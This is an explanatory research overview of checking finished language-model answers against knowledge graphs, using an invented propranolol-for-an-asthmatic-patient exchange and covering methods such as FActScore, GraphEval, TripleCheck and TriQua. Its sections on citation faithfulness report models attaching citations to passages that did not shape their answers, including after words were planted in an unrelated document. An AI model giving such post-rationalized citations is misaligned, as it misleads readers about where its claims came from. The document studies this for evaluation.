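# Checking finished language model answers against knowledge graphs, with medical answers as the test case

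## What does it mean to check a finished answer against a knowledge graph?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that can mix true statements with false ones. Post-hoc fact-checking means looking for the false ones after the model has finished writing, without changing how it writes. One method uses a knowledge graph, a database of entities, such as drugs and diseases, joined by named relations, such as "treats" or "causes". A program splits the answer into small statements, finds their entities in the graph, and compares each statement with the relations it finds there. The model that wrote the answer is the generator, and the whole system that examines the answer is the checker. Much of the research concerns medicine, where large curated graphs already exist and a false statement can injure someone.

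### Terms

*LogosKG* (2026), a paper on searching large graphs quickly, uses the standard definition of a knowledge graph as G = (E, R, T), where E is a set of entities, R a set of relation types, and T a set of triples. A triple has the form (subject, relation, object), for example (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma). A contraindication is a condition that rules out a treatment.

Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, merged 20 resources into PrimeKG, a large medical graph that describes 17,080 diseases with about four million relationships. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* explains that PrimeKG has separate relations for a drug's approved uses (indications), its contraindications and its off-label uses. This separation matters for checking because a drug and a disease can be closely connected when the drug is dangerous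 for patients with that disease.

An atomic claim is a statement small enough to receive a single verdict, and splitting an answer into such claims is called decomposition. Sentences are usually too big to be atomic claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Many checkers write atomic claims as triples to match the form of the graph's contents.

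Sometimes the graph has no direct relation between the two entities in a claim but connects them through other entities. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines such a chain, called an evidence path, as an alternating sequence of entities and relations, and measures its length by the number of relations. For example, if the graph records that propranolol "is a" beta-blocker and that beta-blockers are "contraindicated in" asthma, the path from propranolol to asthma has length two.

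Checkers can also use text as evidence. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *RefChecker* (2024) applies these three outcomes to triples and uses the label "neutral" when the reference is insufficient to decide. The corresponding verdicts on a claim are supported, contradicted and unverified. An unverified claim is one for which the checker found no decisive evidence either way, so it may still be true.

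Checking a claim against a knowledge graph can give a different result from checking it against text. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives retrieved documents before it answers. One example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness associated with aspirin in children, and the entailment model gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported by that text. The graph component gave the claim a plausibility of 0.05, and the combined system correctly rejected it.

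### The propranolol example

Suppose a woman with asthma asks a chatbot whether she can take propranolol to prevent migraine. The chatbot replies that propranolol prevents migraine, that it is a beta-blocker, and that it therefore suits her. The first statement comes from a headache guideline and the second from a drug reference. The chatbot inferred the third. This exchange is invented, but its medical facts are real.

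The two premises are sound. The Danish Headache Society's *Reference programme* (2020) recommends beta-blockers as the first choice for preventing migraine, and finds the evidence strongest for propranolol and metoprolol. A pooled analysis of trials, the *European Headache Federation (EHF) critical re-appraisal and meta-analysis of oral drugs*, also found, with moderate certainty, that propranolol works.

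The conclusion is wrong. *Inderal LA (propranolol hydrochloride) Long-Acting Capsules*, an official drug label published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists bronchial asthma among the contraindications. The same label describes propranolol as a beta-blocker and gives migraine prevention as an approved use, so the two true premises and the fact that shows the conclusion is wrong all appear in one document. The muscle around the airways has beta-2 receptors, and blocking them makes it constrict, according to *Propanolol PI*, an older label for the drug. The body's own adrenaline-like substances normally act on beta-receptors to widen the airways. Propranolol blocks that effect and may provoke an asthma attack.

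A checker would work through the answer in five stages.

It first splits the answer into triples: (propranolol, prevents, migraine), (propranolol, is a, beta-blocker) and (propranolol, suitable for, this patient). These leave out the word "therefore", which has no place in a triple, and the patient's asthma, which she mentioned in her question but the chatbot did not repeat.

The second stage, entity linking, matches each term to its entry in the graph. "Propranolol", "propranolol hydrochloride" and the brand name Inderal should all match the same entry. "This patient" has no match, because a medical graph has no entry for her. A checker that also reads the question can instead rewrite the third claim as one about a patient with asthma.

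The checker then looks up the relations or evidence paths between the matched entities and gives each claim a verdict. If the graph contains the relevant facts from the label, the verdicts would be as follows.

| Claim | Evidence in the graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Propranolol prevents migraine | Indication | Supported |
| Propranolol is a beta-blocker | Drug class | Supported |
| Propranolol suits this patient (checker reads the answer only) | No entry for the patient | Unverified |
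| Propranolol suits a patient with asthma (checker also reads the question) | Contraindication | Contradicted |

Last, the checker combines the verdicts into a judgement on the whole answer, and the result depends heavily on the rule it uses. If it reads only the answer and reports the share of claims that the graph supports, the answer scores two out of three. If it drops claims whose entities it cannot match, as Zhou and colleagues do before they score evidence paths, only the two true claims remain and the dangerous answer gets a full score. A checker that also reads the question and rejects any answer with a contradicted claim would catch the error. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) points out that even an answer that can be derived from graph facts is not guaranteed to be right.

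### Other methods that use graphs

The propranolol walkthrough compares an answer with an external graph that people curated independently of the generator. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) does the same for general text. It highlights each claim, checks it against a trusted graph and shows the reader the evidence. Two other families of methods also turn answers into triples, and researchers describe them in similar language, but neither uses an external graph.

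*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph from the answer itself. A language model extracts the triples, and an entailment model compares each one with the source text that the generator received. If any triple has a probability above 0.5 of being inconsistent with that text, the method flags the whole answer and shows which triple failed. The graph organises the answer, while all the evidence comes from the supplied text.

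Sansford and colleagues tested three entailment models on three sets of machine-written news summaries, with and without the conversion to triples. The conversion raised balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, by a mean of 6.2 points. One model rose from 61.3 to 72.4 on the largest set. On the set with the shortest summaries, about 18 words each, the changes were small and one model did slightly worse. Short texts contain few facts to separate, and the researchers suggest that the conversion may lose some detail.

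These results measure faithfulness to a source, not truth. In the propranolol case, the method could catch the bad conclusion only if something in the supplied documents conflicted with it. The *Revised French guidelines for the diagnosis and management of migraine* show how little evidence of a conflict a document can contain. They give preference to propranolol and metoprolol "in the absence of a contraindication" to beta-blockers, but that sentence names no disease. An entailment model would need information from another source that asthma is a contraindication.

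Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, use no reference at all. They ask the generator the same question several times and test whether the facts in its first answer recur, on the theory that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents. Their system extracts triples from the first answer and from every further sample, reusing the same entity and relation names so that matching facts look alike. In the simplest version, the hallucination score of a fact is

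H = 1 − (number of samples that contain the fact ÷ number of samples).

A fact that appears in 18 of 20 samples scores 0.10, and one that appears in two scores 0.90. Other versions use a language model to judge whether each sample's graph, or its raw text, supports the fact.

On biographies, the raw-text version scored 93.4 out of 100 at detecting false facts, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scored 65.8. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that scores whole sentences, reached 86.2 when Sawczyn and colleagues converted its scores to individual facts. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels for this test by comparing the facts with Wikipedia. When the task was to find false sentences, with human labels, SelfCheckGPT scored slightly higher, at 93.6 against 92.5. So triples helped here mainly by locating the error within a sentence. The best version on biographies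 did not build graphs from the samples, although exact matching of triples did best on a second, more varied dataset.

Repetition is weak evidence of correctness when a model consistently makes the same error. If the generator recommends propranolol to the asthmatic patient in all 20 samples, a consistency check gives that recommendation a hallucination score of zero. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that consistency methods struggle with subtle factual errors. They judge that methods that consult external sources handle factual errors better but are extremely sensitive to the quality of those sources. An external graph can therefore expose an error that the generator makes every time, if the graph contains the relevant fact and the checker finds it.

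### Where the approach came from

Graph-based fact-checking is older than chatbots. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, built a graph of 3 million entities and about 23 million links from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the fact tables beside its articles. They scored a statement by how closely the graph connected its subject to its object. A short path counted in the statement's favour, but less so if it ran through a very general entity such as "United States", which connects to almost everything. For each path they calculated

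W = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ log k),

where k is the number of links that an intermediate entity has and the sum runs over all the intermediate entities. The statement receives the score of its best path. With natural logarithms, a path through one entity with 10 links scores about 0.30, and a path through one with 100,000 links scores about 0.08. A direct link has no intermediate entities and scores 1.

One test of the method used true and false statements about film directors, presidents' spouses and capital cities, with the direct links for the true ones removed from the graph. A true statement outscored a false one at least 95 percent of the time in three of the four subject areas, and 61 percent of the time in the fourth. The remaining indirect connections evidently helped distinguish true statements from false ones.

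However, the formula ignores the relation in the statement, and Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only simple relations such as "is a" and cannot handle negation. This would be dangerous in medicine. If a graph contains the triple (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma), the two entities are directly linked, so the statement "propranolol is suitable in asthma" receives the maximum score of 1. Ciampaglia and colleagues also discarded dates and measurements when they built the graph, so it could not include values such as doses. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues, 2017) improved on the single path by treating the graph as a network through which knowledge flows from subject to object, but its method still took one ready-made triple as input.

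To evaluate long free text, Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies, split each into atomic facts and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A text's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. Human annotators gave ChatGPT an average of 58 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71 percent. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose best variants estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points. It was less reliable on individual facts, which are what a patient would care about.

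The score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates them. These assumptions suit biographies reasonably well but often don't suit medical advice, because a missed contraindication matters far more than a misremembered drug class.

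FActScore also labels a claim "not supported" whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it, though a doctor would treat those two cases very differently. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 43 percent of them. Another 23 percent were mostly claims that the relevant page did not mention.

Neither line of work tested the reasoning in an answer. Ciampaglia and colleagues scored isolated statements whose entities were already in the graph. Min and colleagues could check a whole answer, but they compared it with text and judged each fact separately, without testing whether one followed from the others. Their score also did not penalise omissions. They describe a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she became queen. The chatbot's answer about propranolol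 has both faults, because it uses an invalid "therefore" and does not mention asthma.

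## Why is checking a finished answer harder than supplying sources beforehand?

RAG starts by searching for passages based on the user's question, and the search succeeds if some of them help with the answer. The generator can ignore useless passages and leave out points that none of the passages covers. A checker, by contrast, must give a verdict on every claim in the finished answer, including claims that no retrieved passage mentions, and the text does not reliably show where each claim came from.

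In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built a system that both supplies sources beforehand and checks the finished answer, mainly for questions about cancer treatment. It retrieves seven passages from medical guidelines for each question, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them. The system then splits the answer into atomic claims, with a median of seven per answer, and searches the guidelines again for each claim. A typical answer therefore takes one search to write and seven more to check. Reusing the passages from the first search would avoid the extra searches, but it made the checker miss more errors and raised the share of false alarms. Checking and rewriting an answer used about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as writing it.

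The first search often misses what a checker needs. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts examined the 16 top-ranked passages for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8 percent of the passages were relevant, and 31 percent of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the passages covered 40.7 percent of the facts essential to an adequate answer. A checker that could use only these passages would have to leave many correct claims unverified.

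Evidence from a knowledge graph does not depend on that search, but Zhou and colleagues argue that checking an answer against a medical graph can be more complex than using one to help write it. The checker may have to follow several relations to connect two entities and then measure how well the path fits the claim.

### Where a claim comes from

A sentence in a RAG answer can come from a retrieved passage, from the language model's training, or from an inference that combines the two. Suppose the system in the propranolol example had retrieved only the headache guideline. "Propranolol prevents migraine" would come from the passage, "it is a beta-blocker" from training, and "it suits you" from combining them, but all three would look alike to the reader.

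Other claims repeat details from the user's question, so Vladika and colleagues let their checker use the question as a source. Otherwise, it could mark a patient's own details as false because they don't appear in any guideline.

A model can cite a passage for a claim that came from its training, so a citation does not establish where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by replacing a value in every supplied passage that contained it. If a model still gave the original value, that value must have come from its training. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for between 89 and 100 percent of these claims. Those citations could not support the claims, because no passage still contained the original value. Llama-3.1-8B cited a passage for 66 of 70 claims from training and for 362 of 371 claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation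 barely distinguished the two.

Some references do not come from the search. Kim and colleagues found that 11.1 percent of GPT-4o's references and 34.5 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's matched none of the retrieved passages. In a subset they checked by hand, they could not confirm the existence of 13.3 percent of GPT-4o's unmatched references and 77.2 percent of Llama's.

Claims that a source only partly supports are harder to spot. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body processes the drug, which used a 400 mg dose but did not address whether that dose was safe. A checker that looked only for the number would have found it in the study, even though the study did not support the word "safest".

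### Truth, support and attribution

Blended answers make it easy to confuse three questions: whether a claim is true, whether the sources shown to the reader support it, and whether the answer credits it to the right source. Almost any combination of yes and no is possible across the three.

| Claim | True? | Supported by the sources shown? | Credited to the right source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany, cited to a page on its nightlife although another supplied page states the fact | Yes | Yes | No |
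| Vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, cited to an abstract that does not mention this | Yes | No | No |
| A dose that is now known to be wrong, copied accurately from an old guideline and cited to it | No | Yes | Yes |

Many medical checkers test only whether an answer's sources support its claims. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical search engine that compares each generated claim with retrieved abstracts. The paper distinguishes this from broader fact-checking, which tests whether a claim is true in general. A curated graph can help determine whether a claim is true, but a match in the graph does not mean that the answer's own sources support the claim.

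*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a citation's correctness from its faithfulness. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In their Berlin example, a model may produce "Berlin" from its training and then attach a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the result can look identical to a faithful citation.

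For a patient, the truth of a claim matters more than its origin, but the two are related. Kim and colleagues' experts judged that 94.0 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's statements citing a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3 percent of those citing an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1 versus 95.2 percent. An irrelevant citation is therefore a weak warning sign, since most statements with one were still correct.

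Even a genuine source that supports the claim may not suit the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats suitability as a separate question that depends on factors such as the source's date and the population it covers. The headache guideline in the propranolol example may be unsuitable in this way.

### Citing during writing or afterwards

Making the generator cite its sources as it writes could help a checker trace where claims came from. Wallat and colleagues tested how far such citations can be trusted, using Command R+, a model its developer trained for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The model cited that document in 57 percent of cases when it was a retrieved document the model had previously ignored, and in 12 percent when it was chosen at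 random.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and stricter scoring. They counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same claim as before. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

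Planting words in a passage led the model to cite it for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The models and scoring differ too much to tell why these figures are lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage did contain the words once they were planted. Either way, someone who checked the citation would find matching words and might wrongly conclude that the answer came from that passage.

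The alternative, writing the answer first and looking for sources afterwards, is less common. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58 percent of the methods that use external evidence retrieve it before writing, and 18 percent afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citation during and after writing on four datasets. It reports coverage, which is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines the precision and recall of the citations.

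| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, after | Correctness, during | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific writing) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on every dataset, but its correctness was 19 points lower on FEVER, the dataset closest to fact-checking. The FEVER figures are hard to interpret, because a correctness of 94 percent requires high recall, and Saxena and colleagues define recall in almost the same way as coverage. Human reviewers found that the cited evidence backed all the claims in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of answers with citations made during writing. They also found invented or out-of-collection citations in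 37 percent of cases with the first method and 41 percent with the second, and both rates are far too high for medical use. Adding retrieval made more difference than the timing of citations. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27 to 77 percent.

Finding the passage that supports a claim seems to be harder in biomedical text. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a document and quote the exact passage that supported each claim. In one version, a program then replaced inexact quotations with the closest matching text in the named document. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the score for finding the right passage from 12.80 to 61.87 out of 100 on ASQA, a set of general questions. On the biomedical set BioASQ, that score rose only from 6.18 to 24.23, and the score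 for naming the right document fell from 58.08 to 49.25. Gemma-3-12B instead became better at naming documents on BioASQ and worse at finding passages. BioASQ may be harder partly because models had more documents to choose from, an average of 5.0 per question compared with 1.61 on ASQA.

A search run after the answer is written can find evidence for a claim, but it cannot show what the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful "by design" for this reason. Checking against a knowledge graph has the same limit, because a matching triple supports the claim without showing where the model got it.

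### How TripleCheck works

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a checker developed at the drug company Novo Nordisk that addresses some of these questions separately. It compares each claim with the passages the generator received, makes a second comparison with a biomedical knowledge graph, and reports both results. It leaves the answer unchanged.

TripleCheck extracts triples in two ways. GPT-4.1 splits the answer into short factual statements, which can include facts that a sentence only implies. In parallel, an in-house program identifies entities such as genes, chemicals and diseases, and looks for relations between them that also exist in the graph. TripleCheck merges the two lists, expands abbreviations and links the entities to the graph. A language model then checks whether the triples match the answer. If an entity has no entry in the graph, TripleCheck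 still checks the triple against text.

It then extracts triples from the supplied passages in the same way. If one exactly matches a triple from the answer, the passages directly support that claim. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

For the other comparison, TripleCheck looks for the triple, or a close variant, in the company's own graph, which a program built by extracting relations from scientific papers, clinical trials, patents and other sources. An opposite relation counts as a contradiction, for example if A increases B in the answer but decreases it in the graph. If the graph has neither, TripleCheck collects documents that mention both entities and has the language model judge those. A claim can therefore count as supported by the graph when the evidence is a document.

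The two results place each claim in one of four categories.

| Supplied passages | Graph | Category | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Supports | Fully supported | Established and properly sourced |
| No support | Supports | Supported by graph only | The search or the citation missed a source |
| Support | No support | Supported by context only | A new finding, or a gap in the graph |
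| No support | No support | Unsupported | Possibly invented |

TripleCheck also has separate flags for contradictions in the passages and in the graph. It adds them to the category instead of replacing it, so a reader can see when the evidence conflicts. Ji and colleagues merge the text and graph signals when the graph is decisive and otherwise rely on the text. A single verdict is simpler to read, but it does not show whether a true claim lacked a source.

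For example, TripleCheck turns the sentence "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease" into two triples, one for each half. The first half appears as a claim in SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with research abstracts (TripleCheck's overall F1 score on it was 0.70). According to the benchmark, the supplied abstract does not support the claim. But the claim is an established fact and the graph supports it, so TripleCheck labels it "supported by graph only". A checker that used only the abstract would leave a true statement unverified. González and colleagues recommend finding a suitable source for such a claim instead of treating it as false.

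About 10 percent of the claims that SciFact labels unsupported or contradicted fell into this category. González and colleagues inspected these claims and judged them factual, but report no independent review. The figure is best read as how often the graph supplied evidence that the abstract lacked.

TripleCheck also weakens the separation between truth and support by instructing the language model to accept a claim that is "biologically plausible and consistent with accepted scientific background knowledge", even if the text does not establish every step. The model can then report that a passage supports a claim when the support comes from its training. TripleCheck uses the same instructions for the supplied passages and for the documents it finds through the graph, so one error the model learned in training could affect both results.

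The propranolol error would test another weak point, the set of relations that GPT-4.1 may use when it extracts triples. The set includes "positive cause", "inhibitor" and drug-drug interactions, but not "contraindicated in", so TripleCheck would probably have to catch the error through its search for documents about propranolol and asthma.

One biomedical researcher reviewed TripleCheck's output for 30 pairs of claims and abstracts. The researcher found it useful to see which parts of a claim had support, and took "supported by graph only" as a sign that the search had missed something. The researcher also found claims labeled as supported in SciFact that the abstracts did not substantiate. However, some explanations were as hard to follow as the original papers. The researcher often trusted the graph more than the passages, which could be risky because a program extracted the graph's relations.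 González and colleagues had not yet compared users with and without the tool, so it is unknown whether it improves decisions.

### Why use both

Checking afterwards has practical advantages. It needs only the generator's output, so it works with closed commercial models as well as open ones. Vladika and colleagues applied their system to answers from 16 models without retraining any of them. Checking afterwards also leaves a record that a doctor can inspect. When Vladika and colleagues tested how well their system traced claims to the guidelines, it ranked the correct passage first 75 percent of the time and in the top three 91.9 percent of the time.

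Separate checks against text and graph can also help developers diagnose problems. If many claims have support only in the graph, the search probably needs work. If many have no support in either, the generator may be adding claims that its evidence doesn't support. Kim and colleagues needed 80,482 expert annotations to trace such failures by hand.

An answer still needs checking when sources are supplied beforehand, because the sources can make it worse. In Kim and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-4o's answers that experts judged factual fell from 68.0 percent without RAG to 62.0 percent with it. RAG also lowered the newer GPT-5.4's accuracy on published clinical cases by 5.0 percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain much of the medical knowledge in common collections, so the passages add little and irrelevant ones can mislead. When asked whether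 poison ivy is contagious, Llama-3.1-8B was given passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and used them in its answer. Better search queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of GPT-5.4's loss, but it still scored 1.0 point lower than without RAG.

RAG can also cause omissions, which a claim-by-claim check will not find. When the search returned no evidence for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent when it answered without RAG.

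The generator still needs retrieval for information it could not have learned in training, such as a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. A general medical graph will not contain a patient's records either, so the checker may need the same documents as the generator.

A check afterwards also cannot make up for poor sources or careless writing. Vladika and colleagues' system caught 78 percent of the false claims in the question set they used to develop it, but only 46 to 52 percent in three other sets. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) warns that errors can persist when the checker wrongly approves a claim, and the reader then sees a false statement marked as supported.

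## How is an answer split into triples, and what is lost?

A checker judges only the claims it extracts from an answer. If the extractor misses a claim, or drops a condition from one, the later stages cannot catch an error in the missing part. They may also mark a claim as supported when the evidence backs only a simplified version of what the patient read.

### How extraction works

Most recent checkers use a language model to extract claims. FAITH, Zhou and colleagues' checker, uses GPT-4o to list the medical entities in an answer and then look for relations between them. The prompt includes five examples written by clinicians.

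A single pass can miss claims, so FAITH repeats the request over several rounds. Each round also gives the model another chance to add a claim that the answer does not contain. From the propranolol answer, for instance, it might extract (beta-blockers, prevent, migraine), which sounds reasonable, but the chatbot did not write it. FAITH therefore tells the model to re-examine its list with suspicion, so it can remove such additions.

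Zhou and colleagues tested the extractor on BioRED and DDI13, two collections of biomedical text in which people had marked the entities and relations. They tried a basic prompt alone, with repeated rounds, with critical re-reading, and with both. All four versions did better than QuickUMLS, an older program that recognises medical terms without a language model. Repeated rounds mainly raised recall, the share of the marked items that the extractor found. Critical re-reading helped protect precision, the share of its extractions that were correct. Using both worked best. The choice of model mattered less. GPT-4o barely improved on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did only slightly worse.

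These collections are mostly research abstracts and drug descriptions, which are easier to split than advice to a patient. *MedScore* (2025) describes patient-facing answers as subjective, complex in structure and dependent on context. A sentence such as "if the rash spreads, stop taking it" makes no sense until someone works out which drug "it" refers to. Abbreviations also depend on context. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a triple taken out of its paragraph does not show which.

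Some systems extract each claim and then rewrite it to stand alone, while others resolve references during extraction. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) takes the second approach, giving the model the user's question and the preceding passage along with the text to split. *MedScore* reports that existing methods for making claims stand alone were developed for other subjects and did not adapt well to medical text.

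Small models can learn to extract triples from a large model's output. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split answers into triples, then trained three smaller medical models to reproduce its lists. The small models extracted an average of 3.25, 4.70 and 5.28 claims per answer. Their lists scored between 78.3 and 83.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's, although the exact words overlapped much less. Two annotators rated the quality of the claims between 4.62 and 4.97 out of 5. The model with the highest rating extracted the fewest claims and matched GPT-4.1 least, so the ratings may reflect how sound the listed claims were rather than how complete the list was.

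Ji and colleagues also inspected 50 lists by hand. In 12, the model had split one fact into several redundant claims, which they consider mostly harmless. In eight, it had merged several facts into one. For example, one triple had "GI bleeding and is contraindicated in renal failure" as its object. An entailment model can still compare that phrase with a text, but no graph has an entry for it. Three lists contained an invented claim. In one case, the answer mentioned ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs, and the model added that doctors prefer them to another group for diabetic patients.

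The inspection had no category for missed claims, although an example in the paper seems to contain one. The answer states that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes and that it works by reducing the liver's glucose production. GPT-4.1's list has only the claim about glucose. A small model trained on such lists could learn to leave out treatment recommendations, and a comparison with GPT-4.1 would not reveal the problem.

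### What a plain triple leaves out

Even a complete list can lose meaning. Consider an invented but medically accurate sentence: "Adults can start long-acting propranolol at 80 mg once a day to prevent migraine, but should not stop it suddenly if they have angina." Angina is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, and stopping propranolol abruptly can make it worse. The sentence contains a dose, a population (adults), a negation ("should not") and a condition ("if they have angina"). An extractor might turn it into four plain triples:

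- (propranolol, prevents, migraine)
- (propranolol, has starting dose, 80 mg)
- (adults, can take, propranolol)
- (propranolol, should not be stopped, suddenly)

Each triple is reasonable on its own. But someone could make the sentence dangerous without making any of the triples look wrong.

| Change to the sentence | Effect on the triples | Error that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Once a day" becomes "four times a day" | None | Four times the correct starting dose |
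| "Adults" becomes "children" | (children, can take, propranolol) | An adult dose for a child, because doctors do give some children propranolol |
| "If they have angina" becomes "unless they have angina" | None | Advice that exempts the people most at risk |
| "Should not stop" becomes "can stop" | None, if the extractor ignores negation | The opposite of the correct advice |

Ji and colleagues try to prevent some of these losses by prompting the model to put extra meaning into the relation. Under their instructions, a warning against a drug becomes (Drug A, is not recommended for, Condition B), an uncertain claim keeps words such as "may", and a condition is written as (Drug A, reduces X when, taken with food). This works well for an entailment model, which can read the whole phrase. But a graph has a fixed set of relations, and "reduces X when" is unlikely to be one of them. The checker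 has to translate the phrase into a standard relation such as "treats" before looking it up, and can lose the condition in the process. DRKG, one of the two graphs Ji and colleagues used, records little about a connection beyond its type.

### Adding qualifiers

TriQua keeps the triple but attaches conditions to it. Liu and colleagues write a complex claim as

((subject, relation, object), {(q₁, v₁), …, (qₘ, vₘ)}),

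where each q is the name of a qualifier, such as "time" or "population", and v is its value. A simple claim remains a plain triple. In this form, the propranolol sentence becomes two claims:

- ((propranolol, prevents, migraine), {(population, adults), (starting dose, 80 mg once a day)})
- ((propranolol, should not be stopped, suddenly), {(condition, patient has angina)})

Every change in the table above would now alter one of these claims. The dose and its frequency share one value because a TriQua qualifier can modify only the main triple, not another qualifier. If "once a day" were a separate qualifier, it could seem to describe the migraine.

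A language model then compares each claim with retrieved text. If the text does not support the claim, the model marks which part is wrong. Liu and colleagues count the main triple as one unit and every qualifier as another, remove duplicates, and calculate

TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units.

The propranolol sentence has five units, made up of two main triples and three qualifiers. If only the dose is wrong, the sentence scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. A method that gave one verdict to each main triple together with its qualifiers would score it 0.50. Like FActScore, this formula gives every part equal weight, so even a tenfold overdose would score 0.80. Marking the dose as wrong would be much more useful than giving the score.

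Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with RefChecker, which uses plain triples, and VeriScore, which extracts sentences and tries to keep their modifiers. The results below are for the largest Qwen3.5 model they used.

| Test | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when scoring 157 biographies, against human scores | 8.5 points | 9.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Extracted claims faithful to 200 long answers | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
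| Extracted claims from those answers that stand alone | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| F1 score on short claims with evidence supplied | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |

TriQua's advantage on biographies is small, and RefChecker's scores tracked the human scores about as closely. Most of TriQua's gain there seems to come from partial credit. When Liu and colleagues judged each claim and its qualifiers together with a single verdict, the average error rose to 9.2 points. The loss from using plain triples is clearer in the long answers, which covered subjects from business to virology. RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims from them and TriQua extracted 10,032, although a higher count does not by itself mean better coverage.

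About 39 percent of TriQua's claims from the long answers had at least one qualifier. Two language models judged that TriQua had misused between 1.6 and 2.2 percent of these qualifiers in a harmful way, for example by attaching one qualifier to another. The two models agreed only moderately, so the rates are rough.

None of these tests used a knowledge graph, and none focused on medical advice. TriQua turns each claim back into a line of text to search for evidence. A graph checker could use the qualifiers only if the graph also recorded doses, populations and conditions. Otherwise, it could confirm that propranolol prevents migraine but would have to leave the dose unverified. That would still be better than marking the whole sentence as supported.

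### How much context should a claim carry?

Qualifiers are a recent response to an older dispute over how large each claim should be. Small claims make errors easy to locate but can lose the context that gives them their meaning. Larger claims keep that context, but a single verdict then covers several facts.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argued in *Molecular Facts* that atomic claims are often too small. In one of their examples, the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson shares her name with someone else, so a claim that "Ann Jansson" won an athletics medal can appear true if the checker finds an article about the other person. Adding "the Swedish footballer" to the claim solves the problem. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because an article could support the main fact without mentioning those details.

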